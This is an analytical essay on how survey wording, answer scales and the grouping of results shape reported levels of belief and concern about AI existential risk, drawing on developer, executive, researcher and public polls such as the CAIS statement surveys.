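Some people will give opinions on things they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30% of respondents took a position. That share fell to 10% or less when the researchers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer. Kalton and Schuman describe a stronger method, which is to ask first whether the respondent has an opinion on the subject. This typically raised the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 points compared with surveys that recorded "don't know" only when respondents volunteered it. In one set of experiments the rise was much smaller for a very familiar topic and much larger for an unfamiliar one.

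In most of these experiments, the split among people who gave an opinion hardly changed. This suggests that adding a "don't know" option to a survey on AI would lower the percentage of all respondents who agree but leave the ratio of agree to disagree about the same. This is less certain for web surveys, where respondents can't volunteer "don't know" if it isn't offered. People with no opinion have to guess, skip the question or choose the midpoint, and midpoint answers affect the result differently from guesses.

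Stack Overflow's 2026 survey asked developers how favourable they were to using AI tools in their work, and offered both "neutral" and "not sure" as answers. Only 1.2% chose "not sure", while 15.3% chose "neutral", so most developers who chose "neutral" on this question probably weren't using it to say they had no opinion. But 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, so they knew the subject well. "Not sure" could be a far more common answer to a question about extinction.

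### State of Devs 2026

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) shows how much information is lost when a company reduces a long scale to two percentages. Devographics, which runs several surveys of developers, collected 5,463 responses between July 5 and September 5, 2026. Of those respondents, 4,866 gave their "overall opinion regarding AI" on a nine-point scale. The question doesn't mention danger, so the answers are weak evidence of what developers think about existential risk. But Devographics published every count, so the survey is useful for seeing how grouping the answers affects the result.

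| Answer | Number | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% negative | 314 | 6.5% |
| Mostly negative | 489 | 10.0% |
| Negative | 660 | 13.6% |
| Slightly negative | 451 | 9.3% |
| Neutral | 530 | 10.9% |
| Slightly positive | 729 | 15.0% |
| Positive | 1,087 | 22.3% |
| Mostly positive | 456 | 9.4% |
| 100% positive | 150 | 3.1% |

Of 4,866 developers, 2,422 (49.8%) were positive, 530 (10.9%) neutral and 1,914 (39.3%) negative. But more developers chose one of the two most negative answers (16.5%) than one of the two most positive (12.5%). The median answer was neutral.

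Answers peaked at "negative" and "positive", which partly supports the report's overview in calling developers' views "heavily polarised". But fewer than 10% of respondents chose either end of the scale, while 35% chose neutral or one of the two "slightly" answers beside it. On a scale with fewer points, some of the 1,180 people who answered "slightly positive" or "slightly negative" would probably have chosen neutral. If all of them had, 35% of respondents would have been positive and 30% negative.

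The labels may also have confused some respondents. "Mostly positive" ranks above "positive" on this scale, but in everyday English "mostly positive" implies some reservations. Confusing the two would distort the measure of strong feelings but not the totals for each side.

The overview also differs from the counts, reporting that 49% of developers felt positive about AI and 42% negative. The 49% could be 49.8% with the decimal cut off, but 42% is almost 3 points too high. A different base can't explain this, because it would leave the ratio between the two percentages unchanged. The counts have 1.27 positive developers for every negative one, while the overview has 1.17, or at most 1.19 after allowing for rounding. Either the overview uses other data, such as an earlier count or a subset of respondents, or it contains a mistake. Its burnout figure, 62%, does match the published counts, which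 makes a mistake a little more likely. For the share who felt negative, 39% is the safer figure to cite.

### One set of answers, several percentages

The State of Devs counts give four different shares of positive answers, depending on how one treats the 530 neutral developers and the 597 who gave no answer in the calculation.

| Who counts | Calculation | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2,422 / 5,463 | 44.3% |
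| Everyone who answered | 2,422 / 4,866 | 49.8% |
| Everyone who answered, without neutrals | 2,422 / 4,336 | 55.9% |
| Everyone who answered, if all neutrals had chosen the positive side | 2,952 / 4,866 | 60.7% |

A journalist could use the first row to report that most developers are not positive about AI, or the third row to report that most are. Both calculations are correct, but the first counts people who skipped the question as not positive, and many of them may have closed the questionnaire before reaching it.

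Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) says that 62% "of all respondents" view AI at least somewhat positively, but that is the share of people who answered the question. The survey had 30,903 responses, and only 14,428 people answered this question. The 8,949 who answered favourably are 62% of that group and 29% of everyone who took part.

The last row of the State of Devs table is an upper limit. If A is the share who agree and N the share who are neutral, and a company removes the midpoint so that everyone has to choose, then

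A ≤ new agree share ≤ A + N

as long as nobody who had already taken a side switches. If the neutral respondents split in the same proportions as everyone else, the new share is A / (A + D), where D is the share who disagree. For State of Devs, the limits are 49.8% and 60.7%, and a proportional split gives 55.9%.

For the surveys on existential risk, the limits are often too wide to be very useful, because the companies didn't report the neutral share, N. If a third of JetBrains' respondents were neutral about hostile AGI, a forced choice could have produced any agree share from 19% to 52%, and a proportional split would have given 28%. For the agree share to reach the 49% in the Spiceworks survey, about nine in ten of the neutral developers would have had to choose "agree".

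## What the sentence claims: possibility, prediction, worry or priority

"Agree" can mean different things in two surveys with the same answer options, because the statements differ. A developer who agrees with a statement about AI and extinction may be saying that AI could kill everyone, that it will, that it is a threat today, that they are worried or that governments should act. Gartner's survey of 114 chief information officers separates two of these claims by asking the same people one question about worry and another about action.

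### Five claims about one danger

A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% has a clear answer to only two of the five claims.

| Claim | Typical wording | Does someone who puts the risk at 2% agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI could cause human extinction | Yes |
| Prediction | AI will cause human extinction, or is likely to | No |
| Present threat | AI is an existential threat | Depends on how likely a harm must be to count as a threat |
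| Worry | I am worried that AI will cause human extinction | Depends on the person's temperament |
| Priority | Preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority | Depends on the other problems and on whether prevention would work |

Anyone who thinks that AI will cause extinction, or who calls it an existential threat today, must also accept that it could cause extinction. But someone can accept that possibility without holding either of the other views. If people answer consistently, the possibility claim should therefore get at least as much agreement as either of the other two.

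Calling AI a threat today doesn't imply predicting that it will cause extinction, or vice versa. A loaded gun on a table is a threat even if nobody is likely to fire it. A developer who expects a machine built in 2080 to cause extinction might consider today's AI harmless.

People normally worry about extinction from AI, or make preventing it a priority, only if they think it's possible, because it makes little sense to worry about something impossible or spend money preventing it. But someone can predict extinction without worrying about it or making its prevention a priority. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone and that nothing can stop it may feel resigned, and may see prevention as a waste of money.

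For the person at 2%, some arithmetic shows why priority could go either way. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, in the sense that a 2% chance of losing $100 costs $2 on average. That is an easy case for action, if action helps. Suppose, though, that a research programme would cut the risk from AI from 2% to 1.9%, and that the same money spent on arms control would cut the risk of an equally deadly nuclear war from 1% to 0.8%:

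- AI research: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected lives saved
- arms control: 0.002 × 8 billion = 16 million expected lives saved

Someone who believes these numbers thinks AI is twice as dangerous as nuclear war and would still fund arms control first.

A questionnaire can ask about these judgements separately. The one in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely AI is to cause extinction in the next decade or two, then how much impact extinction would have on society, and later whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or stop. A respondent could answer "2%", "catastrophic" and "slow down" without contradiction. If the same respondent were asked only whether they agree that AI is an existential threat, they would have to combine likelihood and severity into one answer, which would not show how they did it.

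### The survey of 114 chief information officers

Gartner most likely published its undated survey in the second half of 2023. The survey quotes the CAIS statement, so it must be later than May 30, 2023. In Gartner's *One-Minute Insights*, a list of reports that seems to run from newest to oldest, it appears among reports about planning for 2024. The next newer entry describes generative AI as having been a ubiquitous topic for six months, presumably counting from ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

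The 114 respondents were an opt-in sample from Gartner's online community for business and technology leaders. According to Gartner's *Peer-driven Insights and Advice*, members earn points for answering surveys and can exchange them for gift cards. Gartner verifies who its members are, so few of the respondents are likely to have lied about their jobs.

Gartner's question about concern was published with words missing from its definition of an existential threat, which covers anything able to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life limit its potential". Before "its potential", Bostrom's definition has "or permanently and drastically curtail". If Gartner left out only the word "or", its definition covers anything that limits human potential at all, such as a chatbot that makes students worse at writing. Respondents who saw the published wording would have had to guess what it meant,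 but they may have seen a correct version, since the introduction on the same page is also scrambled, which suggests careless publishing.

| Question | Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal concern about AI as an "existential threat to humanity" | None | 19% | 22 |
| | Slight or moderate | 72% | 82 |
| | More than moderate | 9% | 10 |
| The CAIS statement | Agree, completely or somewhat | 67% | 76 |
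| | Disagree | 20% | 23 |
| | Remainder, presumably neutral or unsure | 13% | 15 |

In a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the 67%, 7 for the 20% and 5 for the 9%. The gap between 9% and 67% is much larger than even these wide margins.

Because the same people answered both questions, at least 58% of them (67 − 9) agreed with the CAIS statement while being no more than moderately concerned. A person can consistently support guarding against a risk without being very worried about it, as chief information officers do when they pay for backups in case of fires and floods they don't expect. Conversely, 81% were at least slightly concerned, so at least 14% (81 − 67) were concerned but did not agree that the risk should be a global priority.

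Gartner's report doesn't show how far the 19% with no concern overlap with the 20% who disagreed. An executive with no concern might have agreed with the statement, reasoning that if such a risk exists, someone should reduce it.

Gartner wrote in its summary that "few worry about AI as an existential threat to humanity". That is accurate only if slight and moderate concern don't count as worry. Gartner did not publish separate figures for slight and moderate concern, though people in those two groups may hold quite different views.

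The answers on unemployment also make the summary look doubtful. Some 79% of the executives had at least a slight fear that AI would disrupt the workforce by eliminating jobs (46% slight, 27% moderate and about 6% stronger). Concern about an existential threat was at least as common, at 81%, with about 9% above moderate. The two questions used different words ("fear" and "concerned"), and a difference of three or four people is too small to be meaningful, but these executives were evidently not much more worried about job losses than about an existential threat.

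More respondents, 90%, had some worry about losing control of advanced AI systems, though half of all respondents were only slightly worried. Loss of control could lead to extinction, but the term also covers smaller failures, such as an AI tool deleting the wrong files. Most respondents, 69%, expected AI to have a mostly positive influence on humanity in their lifetimes. At least 36% must have both held that view and agreed with the CAIS statement.

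An editor could therefore accurately report 9%, 67% or 81% in a headline about these 114 people. The figures from the developer and IT surveys, 19% for hostile AGI and 49% for an existential threat, fall within that range.

### The same gaps among the general public

Surveys of the US public also find more support for action than belief in a catastrophe. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 47.9% of Americans agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% called AI safety a top issue without agreeing that extinction was likely. Some of them may have taken "AI safety" to mean things like the safety of self-driving cars.

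The 47.9% looks too high to be a prediction. In the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If the 47.9% were making a prediction, at least 5% of respondents accepted both that AI would probably wipe people out and that people would control it. Someone could hold both views, for instance by expecting a government to use an obedient AI as a weapon. A simpler explanation for much of the overlap is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

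In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, asked people to choose between degrees of likelihood instead of degrees of agreement, and got a very different result. It estimated that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". But it asked about the next 10 and 50 years, while the AIMS statement had no deadline, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the answer format.

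How much people worry about a threat can also differ from how likely they think it is. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, the figures were 62% and 42%. Perhaps some believers expect God to end the world and are at peace with that. The similar totals for AI don't show that the same people gave both answers.

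Many polls ask about worry and possibility in one question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could" and "potentially" both soften the claim, and a threat to survival may not kill anyone, so a respondent can be somewhat concerned without thinking extinction is at all likely. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so at least 13% wanted the standards without being even somewhat concerned about human survival.

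Readers easily mistake worry about a possibility for belief. Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 55% were very or somewhat worried. When a commenter took this to mean that 55% considered AI an existential threat, David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that the question mixed a feeling with a belief about what will happen. Newspaper headlines have the same problem. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) uses both "risk" and "could", and the line below it refers to two thirds of respondents and a "moderate risk". Few people who think about AI would deny some risk that it could do something terrible.

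### What the CAIS statement packs into one sentence

Agreeing with the CAIS statement in full means accepting several things at once:

- A risk of extinction from AI exists. The statement takes this for granted and gives no probability, date or mechanism.
- People can reduce the risk. There would be no point in making mitigation a priority otherwise.
- They should do so, and as a "global priority", which ranks the work above most other problems and implies that it concerns the whole world.
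- The risk belongs "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

A respondent who rejects any one of these claims has a reason to disagree with the whole sentence. We therefore learn more from agreement than from disagreement, at least if the respondent read to the end.

Someone who thinks there is no risk has no good answer, because disagreeing might look like opposition to safety and agreeing concedes a risk they don't believe in. AI researchers have raised a similar objection to a survey of their own field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out that some of the survey's questions assumed that people will eventually build machines able to do every task, which not all researchers believe. He also thought the survey focused too much on how much people should worry, and that a careful analysis of the risks would be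 more useful. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

"Alongside" is the vaguest part of the CAIS statement. Moss suggests that some people read it as claiming that AI is exactly as important as pandemics and nuclear war. Others may take it to mean that AI is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs somewhere on a list of global risks. A developer who ranks nuclear war far above AI would disagree with the statement on the strictest reading but could agree with it on the loosest.

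Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 people in the US about the statement on June 2 and 3, 2023, days after its release. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform that pays participants, and adjusted the results to match the US adult population. Each person was asked how much they agreed with the statement and how much they supported it, with the two questions in random order.

| Answer format | In favour | Neutral | Against |
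|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

The majority hardly changed, but the share who opposed the statement was four points lower than the share who disagreed with it, and the neutral share was six points higher. This may be because people can "disagree" with any part of the sentence, including the comparison with nuclear war, while "oppose" refers more to the proposed action. Everyone answered both versions within minutes of each other, so some people may have tried to be consistent, and the true difference could be larger.

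An estimated 68% of the same respondents worried no more than "a little bit" about AI's negative effects in daily life, so at least 27% of all respondents agreed with the statement without worrying much. Half put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15% or less, so at least 9% agreed with the statement while giving odds that low.

### Why people disagreed with it

People could disagree with the statement because they think AI is safe, or because they think it is dangerous but less urgent than climate change. To find out, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new people recruited from Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023, sorts their 342 explanations by theme. One explanation could contain several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

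| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Part of the statement in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36.0% | The ranking |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The risk itself |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | The timing |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | The risk itself, in most cases |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Unclear |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no emotions | 5.0% | The risk itself |
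| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | The risk itself |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | The risk itself |

Many of the people who preferred other priorities objected to the comparison. One wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and another thought the risks were worth considering "but not to that extreme". Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

To estimate how many people disputed the ranking or the timing, one can add the two shares and subtract the 7.9% who mentioned both:

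36.0 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%

About half of those who disagreed said that AI was less important than other problems or not a threat yet. Between 23% and 41% disputed the risk itself. The share is 23% if everyone who gave one of the other four reasons in that category also said that AI would not cause extinction, and 41% if nobody gave more than one of these reasons. Of all 1,101 people, roughly 15% objected to the ranking or timing and between 7% and 13% denied the risk.

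Rethink Priorities coded only what people wrote, so these figures don't neatly separate believers from sceptics. Someone who writes that climate change matters more may also think extinction from AI is impossible. Moss also warns that people may not know why they disagree and may make up a reason when asked.

The sample was also young, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. Of this younger half, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Older people more often denied that AI would cause extinction (28.4%, compared with 19.1% of younger people). In a sample with the same age mix as all US adults, somewhat fewer of those who disagreed would probably dispute the ranking, and somewhat more would dispute the risk itself.

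The June poll provides a check that doesn't rely on people's explanations. In it, 26% disagreed with the statement, but only an estimated 13% put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. Even if all of those people disagreed, the other half of the disagreement came from people who thought there was at least some chance, though perhaps a tiny one. Moss wrote in a reply to readers that around 30% of respondents had given a figure between 0% and 4%, enough to account for all of the disagreement.

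One reader of the follow-up took the 23.4% to be the share of all people who disbelieve in extinction from AI. Moss explained that it covered only people who disagreed with the statement, and that some who agreed might not believe in the risk either. The same caution applies to Gartner's 20%, which was about 23 executives. Perhaps half of them, as in the US sample, thought other problems were more pressing, but they did not give their reasons.

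### Experiments on the wording

The clearest way to separate these claims would be to give random groups of developers statements that differ in one word or phrase. No such experiment appears to have been published. There also seems to be no published experiment on the general public that asks people whether they agree with statements about AI and compares "could" with "will" or "extinction" with "catastrophe", or that tests the CAIS statement with and without its mention of nuclear war. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey that randomly assigned different questions to AI researchers, including some on extinction, but those questions asked for probabilities rather than agreement.

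Readers of Rethink Priorities' follow-up disagreed about the statement's comparisons. One thought that leaving out climate change had made the statement look right-wing and made people defensive. Another guessed that including it would lose support on both the right and the left, but added that nobody knew the size of the effect or even its direction.

YouGov's April 2023 poll comes close to testing the effect of presupposition. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had asked how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this steered respondents. In the new poll, YouGov moved that material later, first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and then asked about concern only if respondents had not called it impossible, as 10% did. Concern was 46% in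 both polls. The comparison isn't a true experiment, because the polls used different samples and the effects of several changes could have cancelled out, but the result is mildly reassuring.

YouGov first asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about particular causes, and 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should logically fear extinction, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Naming a vivid cause evidently makes people more likely to report concern. Naming AI in a survey may have the same effect, and the CAIS statement names two other dangers as well.

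The poll included one wording experiment, on a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov randomly assigned people to a plain question, a version that cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, or a version with arguments from both sides. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. With about 333 people per version, chance could produce a difference of 7 or 8 points between two groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The version that cited the technology leaders had received 69% support in the earlier poll, shortly after their open letter came out. Support for the same wording therefore fell 8 points between the polls, while the largest difference between versions in the experiment was 4 points.

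*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent experiment, tested how persuasive people find different messages about AI. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, and existential risk scored lowest overall, well behind jobs and children.

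The paper concludes that existential risk is a poor theme for mobilising the public, but people might still agree with a statement about it. Respondents had to pick one of the four messages in every set as the worst, even if they believed them all, and a person can accept that AI might cause extinction and still find a message about children more moving. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could greatly affect the theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as the best about as often as the worst.

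## Choosing from a list of risks, or naming one unprompted

Several large developer surveys ask for the most dangerous aspect of AI, or the biggest worries about it, rather than whether a particular danger is real. Their results measure how prominent one worry is in people's minds compared with others. A developer can believe that AI might end humanity and still not select that answer from a list of risks, because losing their job worries them more.

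Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers believe that AI poses an existential risk. For five of them it is the most worrying thing about AI, for 15 it comes second or third, and for 30 it comes further down. The other 50 don't believe in the risk and never choose it. Four surveys of these same people would give very different percentages:

| What the survey asks | Share for existential risk |
|---|---|
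| Do you agree that AI poses an existential risk? | 50% |
| Choose your three biggest worries from this list | 20% |
| Choose your single biggest worry from this list | 5% |
| Name your single biggest worry, without a list | 5%, or less if some don't think of it |

A headline that only 5% of these developers believe in the risk would leave out nine out of ten believers. The percentage can also change while beliefs stay the same. If layoffs led 10 developers to drop existential risk from their top three, the second figure would fall from 20% to 10%.

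A list can also make a fear seem more common than it is. If the list has no "none of these" option, someone who thinks AI is harmless has to skip the question or tick whichever danger seems most plausible.

### Four dangers in the 2018 Stack Overflow survey

More than 100,000 developers took Stack Overflow's January 2018 survey, which included AI as a new topic (*The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live*, 2018). Respondents picked the most dangerous aspect of AI and the most exciting one from the same four options. The wording below comes from ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Developer Survey*, and most of the percentages come from Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers*. The fairness figures are 100% minus the other three percentages.

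| Aspect of AI | Most dangerous | Most exciting |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms making important decisions | About 28% | 23.5% |
| AI surpassing human intelligence ("the singularity") | About 28% | 23.3% |
| Evolving definitions of "fairness" in algorithmic versus human decisions | About 24% | About 12% |
| Increasing automation of jobs | 19.8% | 40.8% |

Random answers would have given each of the four dangers about 25%. The actual shares were not far from that, which fits Stack Overflow's summary that developers did not agree on the dangers. They agreed much more about the attractions of AI, with job automation well ahead of the other options.

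Dice reported that "only 19.8 percent" of developers considered job automation dangerous. The other 80% had picked something else as *more* dangerous, but many of them may have worried about automation too. Likewise, the 28% for the singularity doesn't mean that the other 72% thought superhuman AI would be safe.

The 28% who named the singularity as the greatest danger may not all have been afraid of it. In a separate question, nearly 73% said they were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers, 19% were more worried, and 8.2% hadn't given it much thought. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% (28 − 19) named the singularity without being more worried than excited.

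In this survey, "the singularity" meant AI surpassing human intelligence, which is also not the same as extinction. Almost as many developers found it the most exciting aspect of AI as found it the most dangerous. Those who found it dangerous may have been thinking of extinction, mass unemployment, or a world run by whoever owns the AI. A developer who feared that a faulty automated system might start a nuclear war could reasonably have ticked "algorithms making important decisions" instead.

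The free-text comments gave a different impression from the list. Stack Overflow wrote that "there was not much serious worry about Skynet" in them, while many developers discussed bias in automated decisions and systems that nobody can inspect. Superhuman AI may have seemed a fair choice among four options but not been what most people wanted to write about. But Stack Overflow didn't count the comments, and people who write comments aren't a representative sample of respondents. "Skynet" also describes a much narrower fear than superhuman AI.

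Grouping the options differently changes the ranking. ADTmag wrote that most respondents were more worried about fairness than about the singularity, although the singularity ranked above fairness in its own list. That is true only if "fairness" includes algorithms making important decisions, since those two options add up to about 52%.

Designers and mobile developers worried most about the singularity. The coverage gives no figures for them, so the difference could be small. The percentages may also describe fewer people than the headlines suggest. In *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow's 2018 Developer Survey* (2018), Silge, the company's data scientist, counts 98,855 usable responses, 67,441 of them complete.

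### Web developers in 2025 and 2026

Devographics asked web developers about existential risk directly in the questionnaire for *State of AI 2025* (2025), which closed on March 10 of that year. Respondents could choose one of five answers to the statement "AI poses an existential risk to humanity", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with "neutral" in the middle, or skip the question. In the Spiceworks survey, 49% of IT professionals agreed with a similar statement.

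Greif (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 web developers and reports in *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* that "most respondents were neutral" about existential risk, "with a slight bias towards optimism". The exact split appears only in a chart, but the description sets rough limits. Assuming more people disagreed than agreed, the agree share was below 25% if more than half chose "neutral". If "neutral" was only the most popular of the five answers, at least a fifth chose it and the agree share was below 40%. Both limits are lower than the Spiceworks figure, although the surveys also differ in occupation and year.

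The 2026 edition also included a list, with the question "Which of these general AI risks and issues are you most concerned about?" Job displacement came first. The hosts of Syntax, a podcast for web developers, read out some of the other results: 45% chose military use of AI and 40% chose its environmental impact, followed by "AI slop" (low-quality generated content) and harm to people's thinking. Respondents could choose more than one answer, since job displacement must have received at least 45%, which brings the top three to at least 130%.

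Neither Greif nor the podcast mentions an item about losing control of AI or about danger to humanity. If the list had one, it probably ranked below these risks, but if it didn't, we can't tell from the results how many respondents would have chosen it. Some of those who ticked "military use" may have been thinking of autonomous weapons that escape human control, and others of a single contract in the news.

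Survey answers depend heavily on which risks are listed, as concern about the environment shows. Greif left the environment out of the 2025 survey almost entirely, for lack of time to address it properly, and a year later 40% of respondents named it among their main concerns. Developers presumably already knew about the electricity use of data centres in 2025, so the concern was probably not new.

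The order of the risks also depends on who fills in the survey. eido-askayo (2026), in *The Hype Meets the Data*, reports that 58% of women and non-binary respondents chose environmental impact, compared with 37% of men. For the two groups to average out at 40%, women and non-binary people can have been only about 14% of those who answered:

0.14 × 58 + 0.86 × 37 ≈ 40

If they had been half of the sample, 47.5% would have chosen the environment. It would then have overtaken military use, assuming men and women were equally concerned about military use.

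### Threatened jobs and mixed feelings

Job displacement can top a list of risks even if most developers feel safe in their own jobs. Stack Overflow asks developers about the threat to their own jobs in a separate question, not as one option in a list of worries. In its 2025 survey, which received over 49,000 responses, 64% saw no threat to their job, and the other 36% either saw one or were unsure (Stack Overflow, 2025).

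At least 45% of web developers put job displacement among their main concerns in 2026. These results are compatible, even leaving aside the different year and sample, because "job displacement" covers everyone's work. An experienced programmer may feel secure while worrying about juniors, translators or call-centre staff. The AI part of Stack Overflow's 2026 overview covers attitudes to AI tools and trust in them but has no figure on threatened jobs, so it doesn't show whether developers have become more worried since 2025.

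In 2018, the fewest Stack Overflow respondents chose job automation as the most dangerous option. The two rankings don't measure how developers' worry about it has changed since, because the 2018 question allowed only one answer out of four and didn't mention military use or the environment. Developers may well have become more worried, now that AI writes much of their code.

JetBrains' 2025 question about AI's growing role in society may also have limited respondents to one answer, in this case one feeling. The four published figures, from hopeful (29%) to fearful (6%), add up to 74%, which leaves about a quarter for other answers. If respondents could pick only one, a developer who was both excited and fearful had to choose the stronger feeling, so the 6% would be a poor estimate of how many developers have any fear of AI.

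On the same survey's AI page, JetBrains says that developers' fears "center on losing control". It was writing about coding, and it mentions the fear together with code quality, security and developers' sense of competence. It also says that developers want to keep the complex and creative tasks for themselves. In discussions of existential risk, "losing control" usually means that humanity can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

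### What worries AI researchers most

An open question lets respondents name a danger that the survey designers never thought of. In the largest such test, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3.4% named existential risk.

The University College London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the open question, so the 3.4% represents about 126 people.

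One researcher read through a tenth of the answers and drafted a set of categories. The team revised the set and then sorted all the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was 16th. But several other categories are closely related to it:

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
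|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

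The last category included an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. By Bostrom's definition, permanent disempowerment can be an existential risk even if everyone survives. But a worry about alignment may only concern a hiring program that doesn't do what its users want.

These five categories add up to 12% if no answer fell into more than one of them, which is more than any single category received. If the answers overlapped as much as possible, the total is 4%. A broad definition of existential risk could therefore give a figure up to three and a half times the published one. Combining categories also raises the figures for competing worries, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The researchers worried mostly about what people do with AI under any grouping, but "16th place" depends heavily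 on how finely the team divided the answers.

The paper's abstract says that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which is a fair description of the result. Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in the title of a post, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. A question about the one thing that worries people most can't support that conclusion, because a researcher who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misinformation would not count towards the 3.4%. Karanam does add that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning future AI.

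For comparison, only 1.4% of the researchers named AI's consumption of energy and resources unprompted, and 1.3% named harm to the environment. These figures don't mean that the other 97% or so think data centres do no environmental harm. When Devographics put the environment on a list and allowed several answers, 40% of web developers ticked it. The groups and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the question format.

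The London survey also included a list of negative effects, taken from a British public survey, so the same people answered in both formats. The three effects chosen most often were cybercrime, disinformation and the use of people's data without consent. In the open answers, only 1.2% mentioned security and 0.9% fraud. Some worries about cybercrime will have been counted under malicious use, but it was evidently not the first danger most of the researchers would write down, even though many chose it from the list.

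Some respondents used their open answers to dismiss or play down the danger, which is better evidence of disbelief than not mentioning it. One researcher wrote of being "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but about how people use much simpler systems. Others complained that the public sees AI as if in a science-fiction film. Hype was the main worry of 5.1%, a larger share than named existential risk.

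Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk, though few of them did. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Among those who agreed, 5% gave an answer that the paper describes as "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who did not.

Scientific American reported that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 5% or more. The two surveys had different samples, but both results could be true of the same people. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a future catastrophe might still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

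### Naming the likeliest causes of extinction

A survey can also ask about extinction and leave respondents to name the causes. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting, an estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. The most common answers were climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Cosmic events such as asteroid strikes were also named much more often than AI, at 25%.

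In 2023, YouGov asked the British public a similar question but let people choose up to three causes from a list. About 17% chose AI or robots.

Writing in an answer takes more effort than ticking it, so one might expect people in the open survey to have given fewer answers. In fact almost everyone named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked about two each. This makes it possible to compare roughly what share of all the answers went to each cause:

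| Cause | Open question, about 300 answers per 100 people | YouGov's list, about 200 answers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 / 300 = 3% | 17 / 200 = 8.5% |
| Climate change | 58 / 300 = 19% | 38 / 200 = 19% |
| Pandemics | 37 / 300 = 12% | 29 / 200 = 14.5% |

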